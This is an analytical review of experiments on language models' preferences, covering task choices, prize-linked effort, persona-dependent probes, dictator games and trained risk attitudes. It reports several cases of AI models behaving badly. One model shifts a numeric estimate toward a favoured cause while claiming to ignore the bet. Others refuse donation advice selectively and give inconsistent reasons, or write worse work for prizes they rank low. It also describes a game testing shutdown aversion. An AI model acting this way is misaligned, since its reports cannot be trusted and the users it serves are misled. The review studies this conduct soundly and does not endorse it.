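Wang and colleagues' experiment with shorter and longer batches used six kinds of work. Three were tedious (converting temperatures, converting numbers to Roman numerals, and sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors, and joke expansions of acronyms). The longer batch was always twice the length of the shorter one, and the pairs ranged from 5 and 10 items to 80 and 160, with fewer for metaphors. Each model made 900 choices.

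A model that takes the shorter batch may simply favour short outputs, so the researchers compared tedious and creative work of the same length. For each model and each kind of work, they fitted the curve

$$P(\text{shorter}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b\log_2 T)}}$$

where $T$ is the average number of tokens in the model's output for the shorter batch, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers. They then averaged the curve over most of the model's range of lengths. If a model takes the shorter batch 80% of the time in tedious work and 50% of the time in creative work, the gap is 0.3.

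The models generally took the shorter batch more often when the work was tedious, and this difference was larger for models that scored higher on a capability index. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. It was 0.58 among the nine that answered without reasoning, which could be chance with so few models.

Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but a model that tries to avoid mistakes would make similar choices. The prompt told the models to print their results without any working. A model that gets each Roman numeral right 99% of the time would get a whole list of 80 right 45% of the time, and a list of 160 only 20% of the time. Writing a metaphor doesn't carry this risk. Developers reward correct answers, so a model may have learned to choose the list it is more likely to get right. The more capable models had larger gaps, which counts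 against this explanation because they presumably make fewer mistakes, though they may also be better at foreseeing them. Testing a tedious task that is hard to get wrong, such as copying out a list of words, would help distinguish tedium aversion from avoiding mistakes.

### Questions and jobs

In the second experiment, a model was given two questions, said which it preferred to answer, and then answered that one. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from the website Quora and covered nine types, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. The other 20 were "leisure" questions. To make these, Wang and colleagues first let the models write essays on any topic. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 84% of the essays "contemplative", and the most common topics were memory and attention. Llama then turned essays into questions that might have prompted them.

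Leisure questions scored highest for nearly every model, often by hundreds of Elo points. Requests to explain a concept and to solve a technical problem came next. Requests to recommend products and to make ethical judgements scored low for all 20 models.

The "leisure" questions come from text that models readily produce, so a model that picks whatever fits its usual style would also pick them. Choosing them therefore doesn't show that a model wants rest. In the study's example, an essay about fungi became a question about why scientists are only now discovering so much about them. That is close to a request to explain a concept, which the models liked anyway.

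Wang and colleagues also labelled 514 questions for 15 features, including how likely the asker was to find an honest answer unwelcome. A high value on this feature lowered a question's rating by 310 Elo points compared with a low one. If two questions were otherwise alike, a model would therefore pick the one rated high on this feature only about 14% of the time. A high risk of harm lowered a question's rating by 120 points, and explicit obscenity lowered it by 463.

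The researchers call this covert sycophancy. Sycophancy in a language model usually means telling users what they want to hear, but here the model avoids the question. The labels came from the models themselves. The aversion also appeared when the researchers used the label that most of the 20 models had given, so it probably doesn't arise only because a model calls a question uncomfortable when it is reluctant to answer it. A more serious limit is that the models could always choose another question. A client who asks an assistant whether her savings will last sends only one, so any reluctance would have to show in the answer, for example as vagueness. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were honest.

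The third experiment offered the models pairs of professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI collection covering 44 occupations. The models preferred professional, scientific and technical work, and gave negative ratings to real estate, retail, and finance and insurance. They agreed less about sectors (a median rank correlation of 0.53) than about types of question (0.79). An assistant that manages a client's savings might therefore choose different work if asked, but the experiment doesn't show whether it manages the savings any less carefully.

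Cycles among the questions became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of this trend comes from position bias, which can produce cycles when the presentation order is random, even if a model otherwise ranks the questions consistently. When Wang and colleagues dropped the six most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation of −0.43 could have been due to chance. For the professional tasks, the correlation without those models was only −0.25, which could also have been due to chance.

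They consider the full results more representative, because a chooser whose choices form cycles is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for predicting a model's behaviour. But the trend in the full results partly reflects a weaker bias in the more capable models, so it is weaker evidence of how consistently they rank the tasks themselves.

### Does the work matter to the model?

Wang and colleagues write that the choices have real consequences for the models, and that the models know this. The researchers didn't offer the same pairs while telling the models that another system would do the work, a comparison that could show whether having to do the work affects the picks.

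In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, the models chose one of two tasks and then did it. When a model chose the same task on both of two occasions, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. The ratings therefore predicted the models' choices, even though the models had to do the work only when choosing. Having to do the work may have changed how the models ranked the tasks, but it did not overturn their rankings.

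The other claim to test is that training did not produce these preferences. Wang and colleagues call many of them emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. They argue that developers reward models for doing tedious work, and that nothing obvious in training would make a model dislike real estate.

This argument relies on outsiders' guesses about training. Developers publish little about their data, and rewarding one kind of behaviour can affect others. If raters mark down unwelcome answers, for example, a model may come to avoid the questions that call for them. Wang and colleagues suggest this kind of origin for covert sycophancy. The preference for questions where a model can be very helpful and do little harm is close to what developers aim for. The researchers had no base models to compare, so they couldn't say which preferences were there before post-training.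 They can support the claim that nobody seems to have intended some of these preferences, but not the stronger claim that training didn't cause them.

### Prizes for good writing

Zhou and Ackerman asked whether a model would work harder for an outcome it ranked highly. The rankings were very orderly. The fitted utilities predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy on average, and they rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved within any one religion, species or country.

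Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. The model did every task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. For example, among outcomes in different countries, GPT-5.4 mini ranked saving 60 people in Indonesia near the top and saving one person in Saudi Arabia near the bottom. Three other models judged which text was better, seeing each pair in both orders but not the outcomes attached to them.

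Of 8,400 pairs, 3,865 had a winner and the rest were ties. The text written for the higher-ranked prize won 51.2% of the decided pairs (95% interval, 48.7% to 53.6%). Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and writing task. Even at the top of the interval, the higher-ranked prize would bring only about three more wins than losses per hundred pairs, because more than half of all pairs were ties.

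A null result like this could mean that the models can't vary the quality of their work on these tasks, or that the judges can't detect the difference. Zhou and Ackerman therefore changed other parts of the prompt and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

| Text that should win or lose | Compared with | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranked prize | Lower-ranked prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
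| Urged to try as hard as possible | Not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| Higher-ranked prize | Care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

Urging the models to try harder improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations. The reports on technical failures became about 66 words longer and proposed more concrete remedies. The models could therefore produce better work, and the judges could detect it. Zhou and Ackerman expected the models to have learned to reject the harmful prizes. After they removed the refusals, the remaining texts written for those prizes were still worse than those written for no prize.

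### Saturated quality and unbelievable sponsors

The higher-ranked prizes didn't lead the models to write better texts, although the last row of the table indicates that the models could have. The hospital prize was also used in the experiment on urging, where the same prompt produced clearly better texts once Zhou and Ackerman added the exhortation. A limit on the models' ability therefore doesn't seem to explain why the prizes didn't improve the result.

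The objection is right for some other tasks. The higher-ranked prizes had no reliable effect on mathematics or programming tests either, but Ackerman has reported that a strongly worded appeal for effort didn't raise scores on such tests, so these tests can't show whether prizes motivate a model.

Post-training may also have cut the link between a model's preferences and the quality of its work, since it rewards good work whatever the topic or the beneficiary. Base models might still have the link, but nobody seems to have tested them in this design. If post-training did cut the link, that would explain the null result, but the model's preference ranking would still not motivate its effort.

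It is harder to rule out that the models ignored the prizes because they didn't believe in the sponsor. A person who thought the competition was a psychology experiment might do the same. Ackerman replies that harmful prizes in the same kind of competition did change the writing, and that models which wrote out their reasoning seldom expressed suspicion. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't make the higher-ranked prizes change their writing either.

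The results with harmful prizes show that the models took in what the prompt said about the prize, but don't quite show that they believed it. Training can make a model react to any mention of serious harm, even in fiction, so a harmful prize might make its writing worse even if it doesn't believe the harm would follow. The models' written reasoning is better evidence of belief, but it is indirect.

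Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable increase in wins as the difference in utility between the prizes grew. This is evidence against another possible objection, that the prizes differed too little. The tenth of pairs with the largest differences did have the highest win rate, at 57.3%. Ackerman attributes this to the policy prizes, where the models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked low. The lowest-ranked included a nationwide ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty. If he is right, a model's ranking can affect its work when an outcome ranks low enough for the model to treat it as harmful. He proposed this explanation after the results were in, so it still needs to be tested separately.

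### Points against shutdown

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested models with a game that penalized them for following their instructions. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points, and the prompt says that its goal is to get as many as possible. The prompt also says that if the model picks 3, it will suffer a consequence, such as shutdown, deletion, more human oversight or less computing power, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In another version, the model gets free time if it picks 2.

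A chooser that dislikes shutdown but values points should pick 3 when the intensity is low and switch at some level. With eight models and six consequences, there were 48 combinations. In 23 of them, the intensity had a statistically significant relationship with the choice. Mikaelson and colleagues classed only five as coherent trade-offs, and found no detectable trade-off in 26. (A percentage in their introduction implies four coherent cases rather than five.)

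They conclude that current models lack unified preferences. The 26 cases are weak evidence for this, because a model that always picks 3 is doing what the prompt asked. It might be indifferent to shutdown, treat the goal in the prompt as binding, or treat shutdown over a number game as implausible. Almost half of the combinations had unstable transitions, where choices did not change in an orderly way as the intensity rose. This is better evidence, because neither obedience nor indifference would produce it.

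### Advice, refusals and accuracy

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the most direct attempt to test whether one preference ranking predicts several kinds of behaviour. Five unnamed models chose between pairs of possible donation recipients, drawn from a list of 72. The rankings based on these choices closely matched the rankings that the models wrote out directly, with correlations of at least 0.91.

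When asked in new conversations which of two recipients a user should give to, the models favoured those they had ranked higher, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. The correlations were only slightly lower when the models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients. These results are less surprising than they may seem, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are similar questions, and a model might answer both by judging which recipient does more good.

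The models often refused to give donation advice, and the researchers repeated the request until they got a valid answer. All five models refused more often when the pair included recipients they had ranked low. When three of the models refused in cases involving their favourite recipients, they nearly always said that giving was a personal decision, but they gave that reason in only 51% to 61% of refusals involving the recipients they ranked lowest. A user who sees one refusal can't tell that the model would have been less likely to refuse for a different recipient.

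Still, these are correlations. A model might both rank a recipient low and refuse to discuss it because the recipient is politically controversial. Slama and colleagues suggest changing a model's internal states to test whether the preference causes the behaviour.

Their test of performance was similar to Zhou and Ackerman's. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the prompt said that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, two showed no relationship, and the fifth tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred. In one of the first two, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Preferences had no significant effect on longer tasks that required tools,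 including some in computer security, but the experiment was too small to detect a slight effect.

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training to be helpful may overpower the models' preferences whenever a user needs help. Or the preferences may be associations learned from text that produce a consistent ranking but don't affect how well a model works. The difference matters for safety because, under the first explanation, preferences could affect behavior where helpfulness training is weaker.

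### When an answer decides the outcome

Other experiments do suggest that outcomes can affect a model's work. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The prompt asked for the most accurate estimate, but most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause.

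In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million spots. It then revised its assumptions several times, getting 48 million and 41 million along the way, and answered 36 million. A summary of its reasoning contained repeated assurances that it was ignoring the bet. Qwen models often wrote openly that they were aiming for the good cause.

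This bet resembles Zhou and Ackerman's competition, since in both a hypothetical payment depends on the model's output. But a model can determine the outcome of the bet by changing one number, whereas writing a slightly better essay only raises the chance of winning by an unknown amount. The bet also sets a good cause against a bad one, while most of the writing prizes were good outcomes of different sizes. The bet is more comparable to the harmful prizes, which did affect the writing.

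Unlike the bet, another of Betley and colleagues' experiments used a ranking measured beforehand. The researchers first asked models to rate how much they liked various human leisure activities. In separate conversations, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT and Gemini models, and some Claude models, more often picked the activity they had rated higher. They remained biased even when they had a tool for choosing randomly.

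In an exploratory experiment outside their main results, Betley and colleagues also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that preferences never affect effort. However, the experiment covered only one kind of task, and the recipient was part of the task rather than a reward for doing it well.

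Nahum and colleagues also report a link with effort. The models' ratings of their own motivation correlated with the judged quality of their work, at 0.33 for ratings given before a task and 0.41 for ratings given after it. But these correlations compare different tasks. One task was to count to a billion, which no model can finish, so a low rating and a poor result could both come from recognising that the task was hopeless. Changing the incentive while keeping the task the same is a fairer test. Promising a reward of $1,000 raised the models' reported motivation and made them more likely to choose a task, but incentives of this kind did not consistently improve their work. Telling them that there was no point in trying did make it worse. However, this is close to instructing them not to try, so its effect is much like that of Zhou and Ackerman's exhortation, but in the opposite direction.

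### Would a desire produce these results?

The experiments conflict only if selecting a task, giving advice and making an effort all express the same disposition, which they need not. A model selects a task by comparing two descriptions in its prompt and printing a letter, and giving advice requires much the same comparison. A prize can improve an essay only if its value affects hundreds of unrelated words, and there is no obvious reason why post-training would teach a model to make that connection. The options also differed, since Wang and colleagues studied tasks, Slama and colleagues studied recipients of donations, and Zhou and Ackerman studied lives and policies. None of them measured selection, advice and effort for the same options in the same models.

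The choices between tasks, the donation advice and the shifted estimates of giraffe spots are what we would expect if models had desires. But we would also expect most of these results if models had learned a ranking that guides their answers whenever a user asks for a comparison. The shifted estimates and the biased "random" picks are stronger evidence of desires, because the user hadn't asked for a comparison. Even these could have a simpler explanation: when several answers seem acceptable, a model may just be more likely to give the more attractive one.

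The writing prizes are a better test of the two accounts. If a model wanted 60 people to live, believed the prompt, and could write better, it should have written better for them than for one person it ranked lower. A learned ranking alone gives no reason to expect this. The models improved when told to try harder, so they weren't like a conscientious translator, whose work is equally good whoever benefits because she always does her best. Someone who works harder when urged, but not when she believes many more lives depend on it, doesn't seem to want to save those lives very much.

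This counts against desires for the outcomes that Zhou and Ackerman offered, as long as the models believed the offers. It is little evidence about desires for the tasks in Wang and colleagues' experiments, because nobody offered those as prizes. An experiment could combine the two designs by telling a model that if it sorts 80 words without a mistake, it may answer a leisure question next, and that otherwise it will have to write a product recommendation. The model could see the promise kept within the same conversation, so it would have less reason to doubt it. If it made fewer mistakes than when the leisure question and the recommendation were swapped, its ranking of tasks would affect how accurately it sorts as well as which task it picks.

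## Does the preference belong to the network, the persona or the prompt?

Most of the experiments so far tested models in their default state, as helpful assistants, and attributed the results to "the model". But one network can produce very different choosers. Suppose a pension fund and a trading firm rent the same language model. The pension fund's system prompt describes a careful adviser called Martha, and the trading firm's describes a bold trader called Max. Offered the same two portfolios, Martha picks the safe one and Max picks the risky one. If a preference explains each pick, it could belong to:

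- the trained weights, which both companies use
- the Assistant, the persona that post-training has made the default
- a single conversation, such as a client's exchange with Martha on Tuesday
- the character that a prompt sets up, such as Martha or Max

If a preference is a ranking that predicts choices, what it belongs to depends on how widely the ranking holds. A ranking that holds under every prompt belongs to the weights. One that holds only when no prompt assigns another character belongs to the Assistant, and one that lasts for a single conversation belongs to that conversation. One network can therefore have preferences at several levels. Martha and Max disagree about risk, but both would presumably take a higher return with less risk.

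This test is enough for prediction, but philosophers also want to know which of these things could have a mind. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behavior as showing that desire, whether or not the desire is real. According to *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), he considers four candidates: the model, the hardware running it, a virtual instance and a conversation thread. Hardware is a poor candidate because a provider can compute successive replies on different machines, and one machine can serve many users. Chalmers chooses virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation.

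In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider the three strongest candidates to be the virtual instance, personas within one instance, and personas across the whole model. They support the virtual instance by arguing that attention, which lets a network use earlier tokens, maintains something like psychological connections through a conversation.

A wish to finish the client's tax return could plausibly belong to the conversation, since it arises and ends there. A risk attitude that appears in thousands of separate conversations is less likely to belong to any one of them. Its common cause must be in the weights or the prompt.

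### Simulators and role-play

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, popularised the view that the network simulates characters and is not itself one of them. The laws of physics produce both cautious and reckless people without being cautious or reckless themselves, and on this view a network could likewise produce both Martha and Max without having a risk attitude.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, add that the network may not even settle on one character. They compare it to the player who answers in a game of 20 questions. A person in that role chooses an object before the first question, but a language model doesn't commit to one, and its answers only narrow down the possible objects. A conversation similarly narrows down the characters who could be speaking. The paper doesn't claim that the network contains an explicit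 list of these characters.

This matters for fitted utility functions. Suppose half the characters compatible with a short prompt always take the safe portfolio and the other half always take the risky one. A researcher who asks once in each of 1,000 new conversations will get about 500 answers of each kind and conclude that the model is indifferent, although none of the characters is. If she asked ten questions in each conversation, the first answer would rule out half the characters, and the next nine answers would agree with it. She would have to swap the portfolios' letter labels between questions, since a model might also repeat the letter it gave earlier.

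A rival view is that a single agent with preferences of its own plays all the characters. If so, Martha's and Max's choices should both lean towards what that agent prefers. This is hard to check from behaviour alone, because experimenters only ever see the network speaking as some character.

### Opposite rankings, shared machinery

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked inside two networks, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B. Each model chose between pairs of tasks and had to complete the one it chose. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary user requests, mathematics problems and requests for help with harmful acts. From the choices, they fitted a utility for each task. They then trained a probe to predict that utility from the network's activations:

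$$\hat{\mu} = w \cdot x + c$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations just after the model has read the task, $w$ gives each activation a weight, and $c$ is a constant. Gilg and colleagues call $w$ the preference vector.

The probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen on tasks it had not seen. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.87 when the training tasks left out a whole topic, such as mathematics. A probe trained on a separate program that only encodes the content of texts did worse.

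The probe also tracked changes in preference. When a prompt included "you adore cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese rose roughly as much as the model's choices shifted. In another test, Gilg and colleagues gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence, for example from a fascination with talks on AI to a dislike of them. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task that matched the changed sentence had the largest change in score of the 50 tasks.

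One test used a character called Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, and wrote a compliant reply to each into the model's turn. With no character prompt, Gemma's harmful exchanges scored 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones. Under the Kross prompt, they scored 1.15 points higher. The content-only probe put harmful exchanges lower in both cases, so the score seems to track what the current character favours as well as what the text is about. But the reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only after the reply. In Qwen, and in both models after the request alone, the gap only shrank.

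Gilg and colleagues compared the Assistant with six prompted characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and Kross, to find out how much the characters share. Kross's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, but when the Assistant's probe was applied to activations from the Kross prompt, it predicted his utilities with a correlation of 0.24. A probe that captured only the Assistant's preferences should have done slightly worse than chance. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation, but the same kind of improvement appeared in all 42 pairings of one character's probe with another's activations.

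The overlap is far from complete. When a probe trained on one character was applied to another (excluding the Assistant), its predictions correlated on average at 0.43 with the new character's utilities, but at 0.67 with the original character's. The predictions therefore still reflected much of the original character's ranking.

Gilg and colleagues then tested whether the vector affects choices. They added it to Gemma's activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from those for the other. Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time when they pushed hardest against it and about 99% of the time when they pushed hardest for it. A random vector had no effect. Under the six character prompts, the average rate went from about 5% to about 95%. They could also make Kross choose harmless tasks, so the vector doesn't simply make the model follow its character prompt more closely. The same method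 had no comparable effect on Qwen.

These results suggest that Gemma uses partly the same internal machinery to rank tasks for different characters, and that the character determines the order. If so, "Gemma prefers harmless tasks" is true of the default Assistant but not of the network as a whole. The machinery may not be specific to wanting, though. The vector also gave true statements higher scores than false ones, and a prompt describing a compulsive liar reversed this in Gemma. The vector may therefore represent what the current character would endorse, including tasks it would want to do.

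Gilg and colleagues found no sign of a single agent behind the different characters. After they accounted for the preferences of the two characters involved, the probes' predictions were no closer to the Assistant's preferences than to those of several other characters. This is evidence against a hidden Assistant, but weaker evidence against a hidden agent whose preferences differ from those of all seven characters, because they had no ranking of such an agent's preferences to compare with the predictions.

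Characters trained into the weights gave mixed results. The probe for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B carried over to eleven versions that other researchers had trained to have particular characters. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be sadistic, the probe for each version failed to predict the other version's utilities, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. It may be that retraining creates a new ranking mechanism while a prompt reuses the old one. Alternatively, larger networks may keep their characters more separate.

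### Dividing a pot of money

A preference for fairness is a good test of how widely a ranking holds, because economists have a standard way to measure it. In the dictator game, player A decides what share of a pot to give to player B. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people care about their own money and also dislike inequality:

$$U = x - a\max(y-x,\,0) - b\max(x-y,\,0)$$

Here $x$ is what the chooser gets, $y$ is what the other person gets, $a$ measures how much the chooser dislikes having less, and $b$ how much she dislikes having more. If A gives away a share $p$ of a pot of size 1, she keeps $1-p$. As long as $p$ is at most one half,

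$$U = (1-p) - b(1-2p) = (1-b) + (2b-1)\,p$$

If $b$ is above ½, the last term is positive and A gains from every increase in $p$ up to an even split. Beyond that, her utility falls because she has less money and less than B, so she gives exactly half. If $b$ is below ½, she gives nothing. With a pot of $10 and a $b$ of 0.6, keeping everything is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to her, less than the 5 she gets from an even split. With a $b$ of 0.4, keeping everything is worth 6, more than the even split.

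In a Federal Reserve working paper, *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had ten open models play this game. In their version, A keeps the whole pot if B refuses the offer, so A has no selfish reason to offer anything. Most of the models offered close to half in at least some versions of the prompt, whatever the size of the pot, but Gemma 3 27B offered nothing.

In several models, the offer depended heavily on the role the prompt gave the model. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving about 1% of the pot when it advised player A. It gave about 44% when the prompt described the game in the third person and told it to be player A, and about 16% when the prompt addressed it directly and the user was the other player.

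Cook and colleagues fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to the offers, with random noise of size $\lambda$. Converted from logarithms, their estimates of $b$ are between 1.5 and 3.7 for every fitted model except Llama 4 Maverick, whose estimate is 0.17. They compare these with human estimates of about 0.42 for $b$ and 0.49 for $a$, and conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

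The formula can't support that comparison. Below an even split, the log odds of an offer rise with $p$ at a rate of $(2b-1)/\lambda$. Above it, they fall at a rate of $(1+2a)/\lambda$. The offers determine these two rates, but two rates aren't enough to determine $a$, $b$ and $\lambda$. For Microsoft's Phi 4, the published estimates are equivalent to a $b$ of 1.48, an $a$ of 1.82 and a $\lambda$ of 0.31. A $b$ of 0.81, an $a$ of 0.24 and a $\lambda$ of 0.10 would predict the same offers. The offers can show whether $b$ is above or below ½, but not by how much. A $b$ above 1 would be very odd, since a person with more money than someone else would throw some of it away just to narrow the gap.

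Some of the models' apparent fairness may also come from mistaking this game for the better-known ultimatum game, in which a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% partly by noting that people commonly accept 40% to 50%. Gemma 3 explained its low offers as a bet that the other player would take something over nothing. Both explanations make sense in the ultimatum game but not in this one.

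### Masks, personas and control vectors

Cook and colleagues tried three ways of changing the models' offers. The first, which they call masking, puts the same payoffs in a different story. In one version, a currency trader holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer refuses, the trader gets the full price. The models' offers generally moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero.

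The second was to assign personas. Cook and colleagues used 60 fictional Americans, such as Kayla, a 54-year-old secretary from Georgia with Southern charm. The assigned persona explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% in every other model they tested this way. Mistral Small 3.1 still offered 45% as an accountant called Kathleen, and wrote that this fitted her professional values.

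These weak effects don't conflict with the strong ones in Gilg and colleagues' experiments. Kayla's description says almost nothing about how she would share money with a stranger, whereas Kross's says that he enjoys suffering. A model playing Kayla may have kept its usual split because nothing in her description implied a different one. Near-even splits persisted after a change of persona in most of the models, but Gemma 3's refusal to share did not, so it seems to belong to Gemma's default persona and not to the weights in general.

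The third method used a control vector. Cook and colleagues gave the models pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent", and took the difference in activations as the vector. Adding the vector while a model played the dictator game moved its offers towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards an even split. At extreme settings, even Gemma 3 began to share. The vector came from the currency story but also worked in the ordinary game, which suggests that the models represent something about fairness that is common to both settings.

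Patience was harder to measure. In the job-search task, the model receives unemployment benefit and a new wage offer each day. If it accepts, it earns that wage every day from then on. There is also a fixed chance each day that it dies. How long it should wait depends on a discount factor $\delta$, the value today of a dollar tomorrow. Suppose the benefit is $50, today's offer is $100, and tomorrow's is certain to be $120. Leaving out the chance of death, waiting is better if

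$$50 + \frac{120\,\delta}{1-\delta} > \frac{100}{1-\delta}$$

which means that $\delta$ must be above 0.71.

The larger models mostly behaved as if they had a minimum acceptable wage, while the smallest, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost any offer. Average estimates of the daily discount factor $\delta$ ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8. Even at 0.8, a dollar in ten days would be worth 11 cents today, so these estimates are implausibly low for humans. They also varied a lot across sets of wages and benefits. Describing the same problem as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised $\delta$ by 0.46 in Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 in Phi 4. Personas made almost no difference. A control vector changed Phi 4's patience but not Gemma 3's.

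The job-search prompt told the models to maximise their lifetime income. An agent doing that would discount a future wage only for the chance of dying before earning it. So a $\delta$ of 0.5 may reflect bad calculation or a rough rule rather than impatience.

### A risk attitude made to order

Unlike prompting, training changes a model's weights. Buchanan and Foster tested whether training can install a preference chosen in advance. They used Llama 3.1 8B, whose risk aversion, $\beta$, was 0.0091 before training. Their two targets were 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and 0.0045, which they call the more risk-averse target even though it is about half the untrained model's value.

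For each pair of portfolios in the training data, the formula from the estimates gave the log odds that a chooser with the target attitude would have. Training adjusted the weights to bring the model's logit gap closer to this number. Other terms in the loss penalised the model for favouring a label, for giving probability to tokens other than the permitted labels, and for changing its odds when a worse third portfolio appeared.

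The table shows the results on portfolio pairs left out of training. A higher $\kappa$ again means more decisive choices. The last column applies the fitted formula to the earlier choice between portfolio A, with an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%, and portfolio B, with 10% and 30%.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Target $\beta$ | Measured $\beta$ | $\kappa$ | Predicted share choosing B |
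|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.0091 | 0.039 | 47% |
| Trained to be almost risk-neutral | 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 1.001 | 98% |
| Trained to be moderately cautious | 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.719 | 61% |

Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. With the standard errors they report (0.000003 and 0.000017), both fall just outside. The estimates miss the targets by 13% and 1.3%, and neither difference would noticeably change the choice between A and B.

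Training also made the choices more orderly. Scores for treating two identical portfolios equally rose from 0.836 to 0.994 and 0.987. The effect of adding a worse third portfolio fell from the equivalent of about 4.1 points of return to about 0.1 and 0.6.

The new attitude is in the weights, so it persists without a prompt. But these measurements all come from the kind of portfolio choice the models were trained on. To show that the weights contain a general attitude to risk, researchers would have to find the same caution when the model places orders, drafts savings plans or chooses between uncertain amounts of work.

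### Is a preference that changes easily still a preference?

One paragraph about Damien Kross can reverse a model's ranking, and a round of training can replace its attitude to risk. One could argue that the model therefore has settings rather than preferences, because a real preference would be harder to change.

The trouble with this argument is that ease of change depends on the available tools as well as on the chooser. Suppose a pill made people enjoy driving. A commuter who took it would switch from the train to the car overnight, but this wouldn't show that she had never preferred the train. Researchers can edit a network's activations and weights far more precisely than anyone can edit a brain. If a desire is an internal state that drives behaviour, their success is even some evidence for preferences, because they found something in the network that controls choices.

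Human preferences also shift without a pill, when only the question changes. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied pairs of bets such as a 90% chance of $4 and a 30% chance of $12, which are both worth $3.60 on average. Many people choose the first bet but ask for a higher price when selling the second. Naming a price seems to draw their attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws it to the chance of winning. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, rather than looking up one they already have, as economists had assumed.

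Language models construct all their answers in this sense, since the network computes its logits anew for every prompt. But a constructed preference can be stable. Few people would sell the $12 bet for a dollar, however you asked them, and Gemma 4's risk aversion barely changed when Buchanan and Foster reworded the menus. People construct answers on the spot mostly when a choice is close or unfamiliar, and models' choices also become unreliable when the options are close.

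Whether a change counts as evidence against a preference therefore depends on what caused it. Changes caused by irrelevant wording or layout are the strongest evidence against one, because a ranking that holds in only one layout predicts little. The compact layout alone brought Llama 3.1 8B about as close to risk neutrality as the training did. The job-search story had opposite effects on Mistral Small 3.1 and Phi 4, which is similar evidence because the wages and the goal stayed the same.

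A change in response to a new reason is different. An adviser who becomes more cautious when a client mentions that she will retire next year has not lost her own preferences. The change in the currency story is partly of this kind, because a discount for an institutional buyer is a business concession, not a share of a gift, and many fair-minded people would refuse to give one for nothing. There was also a good reason for Mistral Small 3.1 to recommend a lower offer as an adviser than it made as a player, since an adviser is supposed to serve player A. It is harder to find a reason for it to give less when the other player is the user.

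Instructions and character prompts change which ranking a model follows. An accountant whose firm tells her to recommend only low-risk funds will do so at work and may still buy shares for herself. With a model, we can remove the instruction and see whether the old ranking returns. If it does, the instruction hid the Assistant's preference without destroying it, and the temporary ranking belongs to the character in the prompt. That ranking can be as predictable as the Assistant's. A prompted character such as Martha may choose safe portfolios in thousands of conversations, in any layout, and for clients her prompt never mentions. She then has a preference in the thin sense, even though deleting one paragraph of the prompt would end it.

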